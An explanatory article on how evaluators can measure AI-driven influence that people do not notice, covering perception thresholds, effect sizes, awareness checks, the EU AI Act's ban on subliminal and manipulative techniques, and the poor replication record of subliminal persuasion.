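# Measuring AI influence that people do not notice

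## What counts as influence below the threshold of perception?

Unnoticed influence is a change in a person's judgement, feeling or choice that the person does not consciously detect. The idea is much older than AI. Psychologists in the twentieth century flashed words and pictures at people too briefly for them to report seeing anything, then looked for changes in what they thought or did. Software has since made another form of unnoticed influence common. Apps smooth skin, video-call tools adjust faces, and writing assistants reword sentences, and people who see the result often get no sign that software changed it.

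Whether an influence counts as below the threshold of perception depends on what exactly the person missed. Suppose a job applicant submits a photograph through an app that lightly retouches it, evening out the skin and slightly brightening the eyes. A recruiter looks at the photograph, reads the CV and rates the applicant's competence at 5 out of 7, but would have given a 4 with the original photograph. In one sense this influence was clearly not below the threshold, because the recruiter saw the photograph perfectly well. But the recruiter did not know that an app had changed it, and would probably reject the suggestion that smooth skin has anything to do with competence.

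### Three things a viewer can miss

A hidden stimulus is one that the person does not perceive. If the app had flashed the word "brilliant" across the photograph for a few milliseconds, the recruiter might have seen only the photograph. Classic subliminal research studied hidden stimuli, with mixed results. They need not be visual. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which sensors in a car tracked energy use and signaled it to the driver through faint vibrations in the seat and seatbelt. Driving became more economical, even among drivers who reported no awareness of the vibrations.

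A viewer can also see the stimulus but miss the alteration, meaning the change that an AI system made to it. The recruiter sees the photograph but misses the retouching, because the retouching is a difference between two photographs and the recruiter has only one. A hidden alteration therefore differs from a faint or fleeting stimulus, and it can be large. If the app gave the applicant a different nose, a recruiter who had never met the applicant would not notice.

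The viewer may also know about the alteration but miss its influence. Suppose the app stamps "retouched" in the corner. The recruiter reads the stamp, resolves to ignore the photograph, and still gives a 5, unaware that they would have given a 4 without the retouching. Labels may therefore do less than people hope because, as Bermúdez and colleagues point out, people who know that someone is nudging them may still respond to the nudge.

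Most AI cases involve a hidden alteration or a hidden influence. Bermúdez and colleagues review the kinds of AI-driven influence that worry ethicists, and none of their examples depends on a stimulus that people cannot perceive. Uber, for instance, discouraged drivers from ending their shifts with messages like "You are $6 away from making $40 in net earnings". Drivers can read the whole message but may not notice that the $40 target is arbitrary and that the phrasing presents stopping work as a loss. Similarly, readers can see an advertisement but may not notice that software matched it to their predicted personality. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann, in *Regulating AI*, reviewed the literature on hidden stimuli and reported no concrete evidence that AI had yet been used to manipulate anyone with them, though they thought AI could in principle adjust the length of a flash to each viewer's eyesight.

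Evidence from one of these cases is therefore a poor guide to another. Even if flashed words don't sell anything, retouched photographs may still do harm, and an experiment in which retouching works doesn't show that flashed words work.

### Subjective and objective thresholds

In the study of perception, a threshold is the intensity (such as brightness, loudness or duration) at which a person starts to perceive a stimulus. But there is more than one way to decide whether someone has perceived it.

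The obvious way to find out whether someone perceived a stimulus is to ask them. The subjective threshold is the level below which a person reports not having perceived it. This threshold depends on self-report, and people differ in how sure they need to be before they say they perceived something. Two recruiters with identical eyesight may both half-see a flashed word, but the more cautious one will deny seeing it.

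The other way is to make people guess. The experimenter shows either the word or a blank, many times, and requires an answer each time. Someone who perceives nothing will be right about half the time. In psychophysics (the measurement of how sensation relates to physical stimuli), the objective threshold is the level below which guesses are no better than chance. A person can say they saw nothing and still guess right 65% of the time over a long run of trials, which means they took in some information. Such a stimulus is below the subjective threshold but above the objective one. This may have been true of the vibrations in the driving experiment, because the drivers' reports of noticing nothing don't show how well they would have guessed.

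Bermúdez and colleagues use the same two terms but define the objective threshold differently. Following Still and Still, they place a stimulus above it when the stimulus is strong enough to affect behaviour. A subliminal stimulus is then one that affects people without their reporting it. Suppose a flashed word leaves guesses at exactly 50% but still raises the recruiter's ratings. A psychophysicist would see this as striking evidence of unconscious influence from below the objective threshold. Under the definition Bermúdez and colleagues use, influence from below that threshold is impossible, because any effect on behaviour puts the word above it. The psychophysical meaning is more useful to an evaluator because it separates the question of whether people could detect the stimulus from the question of whether it changed anything else they did.

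*Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2023) also cites the American Psychological Association's dictionary definition of the absolute threshold as the weakest stimulation that a person can detect on 50% of trials. This is different from the 50% that a person would score by guessing on two-choice trials. Someone who detects the stimulus half the time and guesses on the rest will get about 75% of those trials right. People therefore see a stimulus that is exactly at threshold quite often. Cohen lists fatigue, hunger, age and motivation among the factors that shift the threshold, so the same flash can be hidden from one recruiter and visible to another, or visible to the same recruiter at a different time.

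For the applicant's photograph, these thresholds apply to the difference between the two versions, since the photograph itself is plainly visible. An evaluator could ask recruiters whether anything looked edited, or show them both versions and make them pick the edited one. The two methods may well give different results for the same retouching. Perceptual thresholds don't help with a hidden influence, because a recruiter can't perceive a rating that never happened, at any brightness.

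### Showing that the photograph changed the rating

The example assumed that the original photograph would have earned a 4. In real life nobody knows that, because the recruiter saw only one version and can only guess at their reaction to the other. Showing the same recruiter both versions does not fully solve the problem, because they remember the first when they rate the second.

The standard way around this is a randomised comparison. Researchers randomly assign many recruiters to see either the original photograph or the retouched one, keep everything else the same, and compare the average ratings. Random assignment should make the two groups alike in experience, mood and taste, apart from chance differences, which matter less as the groups grow. If the averages differ by more than chance can explain, the retouching must be the cause. The method suits unnoticed influence well because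 the recruiters need no insight into their own minds. However, it measures only an average effect and cannot identify which recruiters would have rated the applicant differently had they seen the other photograph.

The difference also needs a common scale, since half a point out of 7 may be a lot or a little depending on how much ratings vary anyway. The usual effect size, Cohen's d (after the statistician Jacob Cohen, not the legal scholar), divides the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average. Say the retouched photograph averages 4.6 and the original 4.5, with a standard deviation of 1:

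d = (4.6 − 4.5) / 1 = 0.1

By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so this effect is tiny. If ratings follow a bell curve, then about 53% of the time a randomly chosen recruiter who saw the retouched photograph will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen recruiter who saw the original. If the retouching had no effect, this would happen 50% of the time.

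Tiny effects can matter where there is a cut-off. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of a very large pool, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations raises an average app user's chance of an interview from 10% to nearly 12%. That is almost 190 extra interviews for every 10,000 applicants who use the app, and if the number of interviews is fixed, other applicants lose them.

### What European law prohibits

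The EU AI Act bans some unnoticed influence. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Nobody may sell, deploy or use such a system if its objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, which means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they otherwise would not have taken. The ban applies only if this distortion causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

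The ban has applied since February 2025 and is listed first among the nine prohibited practices in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. Amendments in 2026 left its wording unchanged but added a prohibition on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Enforcement began only recently. Denmark's supervisory authority announced in September 2026 that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

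Companies and regulators turn to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025) for detail. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The guidelines set four conditions that must all hold for a practice to be prohibited: someone sells, deploys or uses the system; it uses one of the listed techniques; the technique materially distorts behaviour, or is meant to; and the distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or probably will. There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distortion and the harm.

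The retouching app has been put on the market, and the recruiter does not know what it did, but the rest of the case for a violation is weaker. The European Commission reads material distortion as a substantial impact and excludes minor influence, and a d of 0.1 looks minor. Harm to a third party counts, so the better-qualified applicant who lost the interview is relevant, but the harm must be significant in each individual case. *Recital 29* of the EU AI Act adds that common and lawful commercial practices, such as those in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Light retouching is therefore very probably legal under this article, even if an evaluator proves that it influenced the recruiter unnoticed.

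The experiment also doesn't match the legal test because it reports an average shift, while the ban depends on whether decisions would have gone the other way. An average shift of 0.1 might mean that every recruiter moved by a tenth of a point, which would change few decisions, or that one recruiter in ten moved by a whole point, which could change a good number of them.

The European Commission sets a fairly relaxed standard of proof. Regulators need not wait for the effects to appear in full if an objective assessment, based on existing scientific knowledge and methods, shows that they are likely. Regulators normally consider the effects on an average member of the targeted group. The Commission takes this approach from consumer law, which uses the average consumer as a legal benchmark and does not require proof that a certain percentage of real consumers were misled. When a system tailors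 its manipulation to individuals, regulators may consider the effects on those individuals instead. A randomised comparison is therefore good evidence in such a case, but the law does not require one.

Television advertising faces a simpler rule. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that EU audiovisual law already prohibits commercial communications that use subliminal techniques. Cohen observes that this older ban is strict and applies without proof that the technique distorted anyone's behaviour.

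### The dispute over "subliminal techniques"

The Act does not define "subliminal techniques", and scholars have argued over the phrase since the first draft of April 2021. In that draft, Article 5(1)(a) covered only subliminal techniques, so its scope depended on how broadly "subliminal" was interpreted.

Under the narrow definition, which is the usual one in psychology, a technique is subliminal when it works through a stimulus that the person is unaware of. This covers the flashed word "brilliant" and a hypothetical case from the European Commission's early briefings, in which an inaudible sound in a truck cab pushes the driver to drive for longer than is safe. It excludes the retouched photograph and nearly everything else that worries people about AI.

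Bermúdez and colleagues therefore propose a broader definition. A technique counts as subliminal if it aims to influence behaviour and the person is likely to remain unaware of the attempt, of how the influence works, or of what it does to their decisions, values or beliefs. The recruiter, for example, may not know about the retouching, may know about it but not that people tend to credit good-looking faces with competence, or may know both but miss the effect because they believe they are immune. One argument for this definition is autonomy, because people can correct a choice that has drifted from their own values only if they notice the drift. Another is that an explanatory recital in the draft mentioned stimuli that people cannot perceive "or other subliminal techniques", which makes little sense if all subliminal techniques use imperceptible stimuli.

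The worry is that this covers everything. Few shoppers could explain how a supermarket layout works on them. Bermúdez and colleagues reply that a technique counts only if it predictably leaves people unaware, and that the ban applies only where there is also distortion and harm. The point about distortion and harm is a good one. The point about predictability is shakier, because they use it to exclude credit-approval software on the ground that its users are not predictably unaware of how it influences them, and it is hard to believe that most loan applicants could explain a credit model. (Huawei funded the work, for what that is worth, though a broad reading is not what a technology company would obviously want.)

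Cohen thinks the draft was wrong to target hidden stimuli. The argument borrows a distinction between hidden content and hidden intent from the philosopher Radim Bělohrad. If a film flashes pictures of cancerous lungs for a millisecond, both the content and the intent are hidden. A gruesome warning label on a cigarette packet hides neither, so it is open persuasion. When a tobacco company pays influencers to include cigarettes in their posts, everyone can see the cigarettes but the purpose is obscure, and this is the case Cohen considers manipulative. A law against hidden stimuli will not cover it, nor will it cover AI's skill at finding a particular person's weak points and choosing when to use them.

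Cohen also doubts that anyone could draw the line between what people can and cannot perceive. Viewers of a KFC commercial could overlook a dollar bill tucked into the lettuce of a burger, and customers of a budget airline overlook the free option to skip seat selection, which appears in small print at the bottom of the page. Both are visible to anyone who pays enough attention. A legal standard based on average perception would also give less protection to people whose senses are weaker than average.

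Cohen seems right about where the danger lies, but intent is hard to evaluate. Every recruiter knows that applicants try to look good, so the intent behind the photograph is hardly a secret, and if the app retouches by default, even the applicant may not know the photograph was altered. An experiment can establish whether recruiters noticed the alteration more easily than what anyone meant by it. The ban also covers systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending them to.

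Lawmakers partly settled the dispute. In June 2023 the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the article, as Zhong and colleagues recount, and the final law kept the addition. It also kept the word "subliminal", which some critics had wanted removed, but Recital 29 of the EU AI Act now mentions "other manipulative or deceptive techniques" where the draft had "other subliminal techniques". That change undercut the textual argument for the broad definition, and one might have expected the narrow definition to win.

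The European Commission describes subliminal techniques broadly, as capable of influencing people who remain unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on their decisions, values and opinions. Most of its examples are traditional hidden stimuli, such as flashed images and masked sounds, but it also includes misdirection, where a system draws attention to one thing so that people overlook another. Legal scholars also use the word "subliminal" loosely. *Regulating the Unseen* (Denemark, 2025) applies it to deepfakes, microtargeting and bot-driven amplification. Yet the Commission wants the EU AI Act's prohibitions as a whole to be interpreted narrowly, because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It is not obvious how a court would reconcile that narrow interpretation with the broad description of subliminal techniques.

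The label "subliminal" can still matter in borderline cases. In the Commission's reading, a purposefully manipulative technique must aim to influence people, and a deceptive one must involve false or misleading information. An app that retouches every photograph simply because users like the result does not clearly do either, so "subliminal" may be the only label left for influence that nobody planned or noticed. Applying it requires some way to tell whether people were unaware of the influence. Bermúdez and colleagues say that measures for this still need to be developed, one for each part of their definition, and the Commission's guidelines provide none.

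## How can an evaluator show that someone did not notice?

Suppose a randomised comparison has shown that retouching raises competence ratings. To call that influence unnoticed, an evaluator also needs evidence about what the recruiters noticed. This evidence is harder to get right because a sloppy awareness check will usually help the evaluator's case by failing to find awareness, whereas a sloppy rating experiment will usually hurt it by failing to find an effect.

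### Asking people what they noticed

The least sensitive check is an open question, such as "Did anything strike you about the photographs?" The question doesn't hint at the answer, so a recruiter who says the skin looked airbrushed almost certainly noticed it. Not mentioning the skin is much weaker evidence that the recruiter didn't notice, because they may have forgotten it, thought it too trivial to mention, or not wanted to admit to studying the applicant's face.

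In funnel debriefing, the evaluator tries to draw out more by asking increasingly specific questions. They might ask what the study was about, then whether anything seemed odd about the photographs, then whether any looked edited, and finally explain that an app retouched some of them and ask which. The order matters because each question gives away more than the last. A recruiter who mentions retouching at the first question noticed it unprompted, but one who agrees at the third that a photograph "did look a bit edited" may have noticed at the time or may have got the idea from the question.

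To account for general suspicion, the evaluator can ask the same questions of recruiters who saw the original photograph. If 30% of the retouched group and 28% of the original group say that the photograph looked edited, most of those answers reflect general suspicion. The comparison does not correct for forgetting, though, and a debriefing at the end of a long session relies heavily on memory. Some studies of unconscious processing nevertheless use a debriefing as their only awareness check, according to *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025).

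People's answers about the influence itself are even harder to check. Stafford (2014), in *The perspectival shift*, criticises psychologists who find a cause by comparing group averages and then attribute it to the reasoning of individual participants. An evaluator can show that an AI influenced recruiters on average and that nearly all of them deny it, but not that any particular recruiter is mistaken.

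Confidence ratings pick up fainter impressions. The participant judges each photograph as it appears and says how sure they are, or how clearly they saw the thing in question. Vision researchers often use the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which has four levels: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience and a clear one. An evaluator can also compare the ratings with how accurate the judgments were. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes an 1884 experiment in which Peirce and Jastrow pressed two nearly equal weights on a person's finger and asked which was heavier. People beat chance even when they rated their confidence at zero, meaning they had no preference for either answer, so they had taken in more than they reported.

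Ratings are still self-reports, so they depend on how cautious each person is. Stockart and colleagues recommend catch trials, in which there is nothing to find, to measure how readily each person reports seeing something. In the hiring example, the catch trials could use unretouched photographs.

### Making people choose

A forced-choice test requires people to give an answer. The recruiter sees two photographs and must pick the retouched one, even if the choice feels like a guess. Alternatively, the recruiter sees one photograph at a time and must call it "altered" or "unaltered". A cautious person can still answer "unaltered" nearly every time in this second version, but d′ (pronounced "d-prime") corrects for that.

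The calculation needs two numbers. The hit rate is the share of altered photographs that the recruiter calls altered. The false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered photographs that the recruiter calls altered. Then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(84%) is about 1. Someone who cannot tell the photographs apart will have equal rates and a d′ of 0. Now take a recruiter who calls 60% of the altered photographs and 50% of the unaltered ones "altered":

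d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.50) ≈ 0.25 − 0 = 0.25

A more cautious recruiter might say "altered" to 23% of the altered photographs and 16% of the unaltered ones. That recruiter reports far fewer alterations, but d′ is again about 0.25 because the two recruiters are equally good at telling the photographs apart. Simply counting how many people noticed would have made them look very different.

A d′ of 0.25 is not much. The first recruiter is right about 60% of the altered photographs and 50% of the unaltered ones, or 55% overall if there are equal numbers of each. Choosing between two photographs is slightly easier because each one provides evidence. The expected score is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ reverses z and turns a position back into a percentage:

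Φ(0.25/1.41) = Φ(0.18) ≈ 57%

This formula treats the two photographs as separate pieces of evidence, such as portraits of different people. If they are two versions of the same portrait, the recruiter can compare them detail by detail and will probably do much better.

A forced-choice test can therefore be too strict. The recruiter who rated the applicant had no original photograph to compare with and no reason to look for retouching. If people pass a side-by-side test, they can see the difference when they search for it, but they might not notice it while reading a CV. Judging one photograph at a time is closer to real hiring, though participants still know what to look for.

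A test can also miss what people noticed. Stockart and colleagues warn that people who fail at nearly every trial may lose interest and press keys at random, and that people are tired when the test comes at the end of a session. The test may also ask about the wrong feature. If the evaluator asks whether the app changed the applicant's nose, a recruiter who noticed the smooth skin will score at chance.

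### How many trials a check needs

A recruiter who picks the right photograph 57% of the time is picking up something about the retouching. To tell that recruiter from one who is purely guessing takes a surprisingly long test. Suppose the evaluator uses the conventional 5% significance level and wants 80% power, meaning that the test will detect a true score of 57% four times out of five. The number of trials is roughly:

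n ≈ [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.495) / 0.071]² ≈ 390

The 0.071 is the gap between the 50% expected from guessing and the recruiter's true score, 57.1% before rounding. The 0.5 and 0.495 are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer at those two scores. The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and 80% power.

Most checks are much shorter. Stockart and colleagues cite a reanalysis of 12 studies in which the forced-choice check averaged 82 trials, compared with 335 for the measure of the effect. A test with 82 pairs will miss the 57% recruiter about four times in five. A check with 20 pairs is almost useless, because someone who gets exactly 10 right has a 95% confidence interval from about 27% to 73% correct, and a true score of 73% would mean a d′ of almost 0.9.

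An evaluator can spread the 390 trials over 390 recruiters who judge one pair each. That is much more practical, but it measures only the average. A group score of 57% may mean that everyone faintly senses the retouching, or that 14% of recruiters spot it every time and the rest guess. In the second case, the 14% could account for the whole effect on ratings, because if each of them gave 0.7 points more, the group average would rise by 0.1.

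### An effect without detection

The classic method of arguing for unconscious influence is the dissociation method. Researchers show that a stimulus changes people's behaviour and that people cannot detect the stimulus, then conclude that it worked without awareness.

In a well-known 1998 experiment by Dehaene and colleagues, a number appeared for 43 milliseconds between two strings of random letters, which made it very hard to see. A clearly visible number followed, and participants sorted it as smaller or larger than 5. They were about 24 milliseconds faster when the hidden number was on the same side of 5 as the visible one, an effect that psychologists call priming. In separate tests, other participants did not do significantly better than chance at saying whether there was a hidden number, or at distinguishing a hidden number from a string of letters.

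Detection that is "not significantly" above chance may still be real, because the check may be too small to show it. Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, repeated the experiment with 24 participants and a longer check, which asked whether the hidden number was smaller or larger than 5. Detection had a d′ of 0.26, clearly above chance. They then reanalysed only the first 7 participants and the first 112 trials of each, to match the size of one of the original checks. The d′ rose slightly to 0.31 but was no longer significant. The original participants could probably also detect the numbers a little, but the check was too small to show it.

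Researchers often mistake a non-significant awareness check for proof that people were unaware. Shanks describes a meta-analysis of 67 experiments on a form of visual learning, all with non-significant awareness checks. Pooled together, the results showed small but clear awareness (a Cohen's d of 0.16). The average check had a power of about 0.2, so it would have missed such awareness about four times out of five.

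A larger check does not fix the method if researchers then compare two measures of unequal sensitivity. Meyen and colleagues explain this with an example about babies. Newborn boys weigh slightly more than newborn girls, so someone who knows only a baby's weight can guess its sex correctly about 55% of the time, only slightly better than chance. If the same person reports the weights of 3,000 girls and 3,000 boys, the difference between the two averages will be unmistakable. A researcher using the dissociation method would conclude that the weight reports show a knowledge of sex that the guesses lack, but the two tasks use exactly the same information. The averages differ clearly because averaging over thousands of babies removes the noise that affects each individual guess.

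Priming experiments do the same thing when they average reaction times over many trials but score detection one trial at a time. To claim that behaviour reflects more than people can report, researchers need what Meyen and colleagues call an indirect task advantage, which is a higher d′ for the effect on behaviour than for detection. Meyen's team calculated the d′ for behaviour by splitting each participant's reaction times at the median, then counting a fast response as a guess that the two numbers were on the same side of 5 and a slow one as a guess that they were not. In their repeat of the Dehaene experiment, d′ was 0.25 for these guesses and 0.26 for detection, so the hidden numbers influenced people about as much as people could detect them.

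Meyen and colleagues then reanalysed 15 influential studies, which had claimed such an advantage in 44 comparisons. They found the advantage in only 8 of the 44 and no significant difference in 35. In the remaining comparison, the direct test was more sensitive.

Those 35 results need the same caution as a failed awareness check, because a non-significant difference doesn't show that the two measures are equal. *The Conscious Side of 'Subliminal' Linguistic Priming* analyzes one small experiment in which the d′ was 0.087 for priming and 0.031 for detection. The first is nearly three times the second, but the difference is far from significant, so data like these can't show either that the measures differ or that they are equal. The repeat of the Dehaene experiment is stronger evidence, since its 95% confidence interval puts any advantage for priming below about 0.12.

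In a study of retouching, an effect on ratings with a Cohen's d of 0.1 can be treated as roughly equivalent to a d′ of 0.1. Someone who knew only a recruiter's rating could then guess correctly about 52% of the time which photograph the recruiter had seen. To show that the ratings respond to retouching that recruiters cannot detect, the check would have to rule out a detection d′ as low as 0.1. That requires distinguishing 53% correct from 50% in the two-photograph test, which takes about 2,500 trials.

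### Dropping the people who noticed

When a check shows that some participants noticed, dropping them and finding the effect in the rest does not prove that the rest were responding to something they didn't notice. Shanks uses an experiment on visual search to explain why.

Forty participants looked for a letter T among eleven Ls. Some layouts repeated with the T in the same place, and by the end participants found it about 81 milliseconds faster in those layouts than in new ones. The experimenters then replaced the T with another L and asked which quarter of the screen the T belonged in. The group averaged 31% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, so some people knew something about the layouts, but 14 of the 40 scored at or below 25%. By the usual reasoning, those 14 had learned the layouts unconsciously, because they had been 116 milliseconds faster on the repeated ones.

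But a score on a short test reflects both knowledge and luck. Someone who knows a little will sometimes guess badly and score below 25%, and someone who knows nothing will sometimes guess well and score above it. The luck roughly evens out over all 40 participants, but not among the 14, because an evaluator who picks the lowest scorers also picks the people with the worst luck.

Bad luck does not carry over to another test, so the scores of these 14 people should rise if they take a second one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Shanks could check for it because the awareness test had two halves, and the scores above come from the first. In the second half, 9 of the 14 did better, 2 did worse and 3 stayed the same. Their average rose by 8 percentage points, to above chance. The "unaware" group evidently included people who knew something about the layouts.

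The worse the check, the more convincing the false result. Imagine an awareness test that is literally a coin toss, with heads for "aware" and tails for "unaware". The tails group will show the full effect on behaviour, since it is just a random half of the participants. More generally, if r is the correlation between the awareness score and the effect on behaviour, the expected relationship is:

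z(effect) = r × z(awareness)

Here z is the distance of a person or group from the average, in standard deviations. The 14 participants were 1.04 standard deviations below average on awareness, and the correlation was 0.10, so from luck alone we would expect their speed-up to be 0.10 standard deviations below average. Their actual speed-up was above average, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance.

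Shanks also simulated 200 people whose awareness and behaviour both depended on a single shared quantity, plus noise. Unconscious influence was impossible in this simulation, because anyone with no actual awareness would show no effect on average. The whole group showed an effect of 101 milliseconds, and the people who scored zero or less on awareness still showed an effect of 64 milliseconds.

Sklar and colleagues reported that people could do subtraction with sums they did not consciously see, but 34 of the 42 participants scored above chance on the awareness test. The researchers dropped 25 people and found the effect in the remaining 17. Shanks calculates that regression to the mean could just about account for the effect. The recommended safeguard is to use two independent measures of awareness. For example, an evaluator can select people using the odd-numbered trials of a test, then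 check that they are at chance on the even-numbered trials.

That safeguard is not enough for the retouching experiment, where each recruiter sees only one version of the photograph. In the visual search experiment, everyone saw both repeated and new layouts, so the comparison stayed fair no matter who dropped out. Random assignment makes the two groups of recruiters alike at the start, but only one group has any retouching to notice, so excluding recruiters who notice it can make the groups differ.

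Suppose retouching has no effect on ratings. In each group, half the recruiters are sceptics who give the applicant a 4 and half are generous and give a 5, so both groups average 4.5. Now suppose that 60% of the sceptics in the retouched group spot the retouching, and the evaluator drops them. Of every 100 recruiters in that group, 20 sceptics and 50 generous recruiters remain, and they average 4.7. Retouching now appears to raise ratings by 0.2 points among people who didn't notice it, but the difference comes entirely from dropping the sceptics and would appear even if the awareness check were perfect.

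The same thing can happen whenever an evaluator selects people on something measured after exposure that the retouching could have affected, such as how long they looked at the photograph. Keeping everyone in the analysis and estimating how many people notice from a separate random sample is safer. An evaluator could also test beforehand how well recruiters spot retouching in other photographs and then compare recruiters of equal skill, but the test would reveal to them what the study is about.

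### The case for unconscious influence

The sceptics have had the stronger argument so far, but some researchers think it is unfair to require that people guess no better than chance. Someone might report seeing nothing and still guess right 57% of the time. A sceptic will say that this person saw a little and was too cautious to admit it, while a defender of unconscious processing will say that it guided the guesses. If the defender is right, the requirement excludes real cases of unconscious processing.

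Micher, Mazenko and Lamy (2024), in *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception*, offer evidence for the defender. A hidden stimulus influenced both fast and slow responses when participants said they had seen it, but only fast responses when they said it was invisible. If they had been seeing it faintly and denying it, one would expect some influence on the slow responses too. The argument is clever because it compares the pattern of the effect, so nobody has to score exactly at chance.

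*Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach* (Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues, 2026) is perhaps the most careful recent defence. Only six people took part, but each completed between 3,360 and 4,032 trials of each task in the main sessions. They saw an arrow for 12.5 milliseconds and then, after a short delay, a larger arrow that masked it. In some blocks they reported the direction of the hidden arrow, and in others they reported the direction of the visible one as fast as they could. They practised beforehand, and the experimenters mixed in easy trials so that nobody would give up.

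Three of the six met both of the usual demands at one or more delays. They showed clear priming, and there was positive evidence that they were at chance on the hidden arrow, not just a failure to find detection. They also showed the indirect task advantage that Meyen and colleagues ask for. This result is hard to dismiss as the product of a weak check or of selection after the fact.

Sceptics can also draw on the same experiment, though. As a group, participants beat chance at every delay in the main sessions, but in a first session, with little practice, they were at or near chance at the shortest delays. Training may partly explain the improvement, although the experimenters changed several things at once and some people did well from the start. If training does help, many "unaware" participants in older studies may simply not have known how to do the test. The conclusion also assumes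 that the detection test is at least as sensitive to the hidden arrow as the priming task is, and Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still debate this.

The result can depend on how an evaluator checks for awareness and analyzes the data. Prieto, Montoro and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of an Integrative Method to Study Unconscious Processing*, ran four experiments with both ratings and forced-choice tests, some during the main task and some in separate blocks. The awareness measures correlated strongly with each other, but different methods of analysis led to different conclusions about how much people processed unconsciously. Rothkirch and Hesselmann (2017), in *What We Talk about When We Talk about Unconscious Processing*, argue that this freedom of choice inevitably leads researchers to overestimate unconscious processes. An evaluator should therefore choose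 the check and the analysis before seeing any data, and publish the plan.

### What the specialists recommend

The recommendations by Stockart and colleagues are the closest the field has to a common standard. A group of 32 researchers debated methods over three meetings and kept the proposals that at least two thirds of them supported. The signatories include Shanks and Meyen as well as Micher, Lamy and van Gaal, so the paper represents more than one camp. It contains ten recommendations and nine issues on which the group could not agree.

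Several of the group's ten recommendations apply easily to altered photographs. Researchers should collect both self-reports and forced-choice answers, with the forced-choice question about the feature that supposedly causes the effect. They should use enough trials to measure awareness precisely, and explain why their results do not come from people who were aware but were misclassified as unaware. A non-significant result is not enough to claim unawareness. The group recommends positive evidence of absence, either from Bayesian statistics or from an equivalence test, which checks whether detection is smaller than a limit set in advance.

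The group prefers to measure awareness on every trial, since attention drifts and a stimulus that is invisible on one trial may be visible on the next. This does not work well for retouched photographs, because a recruiter who has to say after every CV whether the photograph looked edited will start inspecting photographs. Stockart and colleagues accept that some experiments have to test awareness separately, and experiments on retouching are surely among them.

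Researchers have not settled whether they need to show a complete lack of awareness. Some prefer to look for a double dissociation, in which a change to the experiment moves the effect and its detectability in opposite directions. Suppose brightening the eyes raises ratings more than smoothing the skin does, but recruiters detect it less often. That result would be hard to explain by noticing alone, even if recruiters detect both kinds of retouching better than chance. Critics reply that a single process can sometimes produce this pattern, and the method often needs many participants.

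Phillips, in *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, welcomes most of the recommendations but expects the disagreement to continue, because it comes from different theories of what consciousness is. That seems right about the 57% guesser, whom better data will not classify. An evaluator of AI systems can often avoid this dispute. Stockart and colleagues are concerned with things that people do not consciously perceive, and they exclude cases where people see something and miss only its effect on them. The recruiter does see the smooth skin. To show that the retouching went unnoticed, the evaluator needs to know whether recruiters noticed it while reading CVs, and a funnel debriefing with a comparison group addresses that more directly than a forced-choice test does. The forced-choice score still gives a rough upper limit on noticing, since people who cannot find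 the retouching when looking for it are unlikely to have spotted it when they were not.

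## Has subliminal persuasion been replicated?

Persuasion with hidden stimuli has a poor replication record. The most famous reported success was a hoax, and the average effect on what people buy is close to zero. The best modern findings apply only to people in a particular state, such as thirst, and attempts to replicate them have had mixed results.

### The cinema and the tapes

On 12 September 1957 James Vicary, a market researcher, called a press conference about an experiment at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey. According to Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior*, Vicary had flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" onto the screen every five seconds during the film *Picnic* over six weeks that summer. Popcorn sales supposedly rose by 57.5% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%, according to Appel's *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*. The two accounts disagree on the length of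 the flash. Scientific American gives three milliseconds, while Appel gives 1/3,000 of a second, a ninth as long.

Five years later Vicary told the trade magazine *Advertising Age* that the data were "too small to be meaningful", as Ornes (2008) recounts in *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* Most psychologists who mention the study now call it a hoax. But the review article *Subliminal Priming* (2018) reports the sales increases as if they were real.

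Makers of self-help tapes claimed that messages too faint to hear would improve a listener's memory or self-esteem. Greenwald and colleagues (1991) tested this claim in *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, running the same experiment three times with 237 people in all. The participants all wanted the benefit they were promised, and they used the tapes for a month as the manufacturers advised. The researchers had swapped some of the labels, so some people who thought they had a memory tape were listening to a self-esteem tape, and vice versa. This let them check whether any improvement matched the hidden message on the tape, as the makers claimed, or depended more on the label, as it should if people improve because they expect to.

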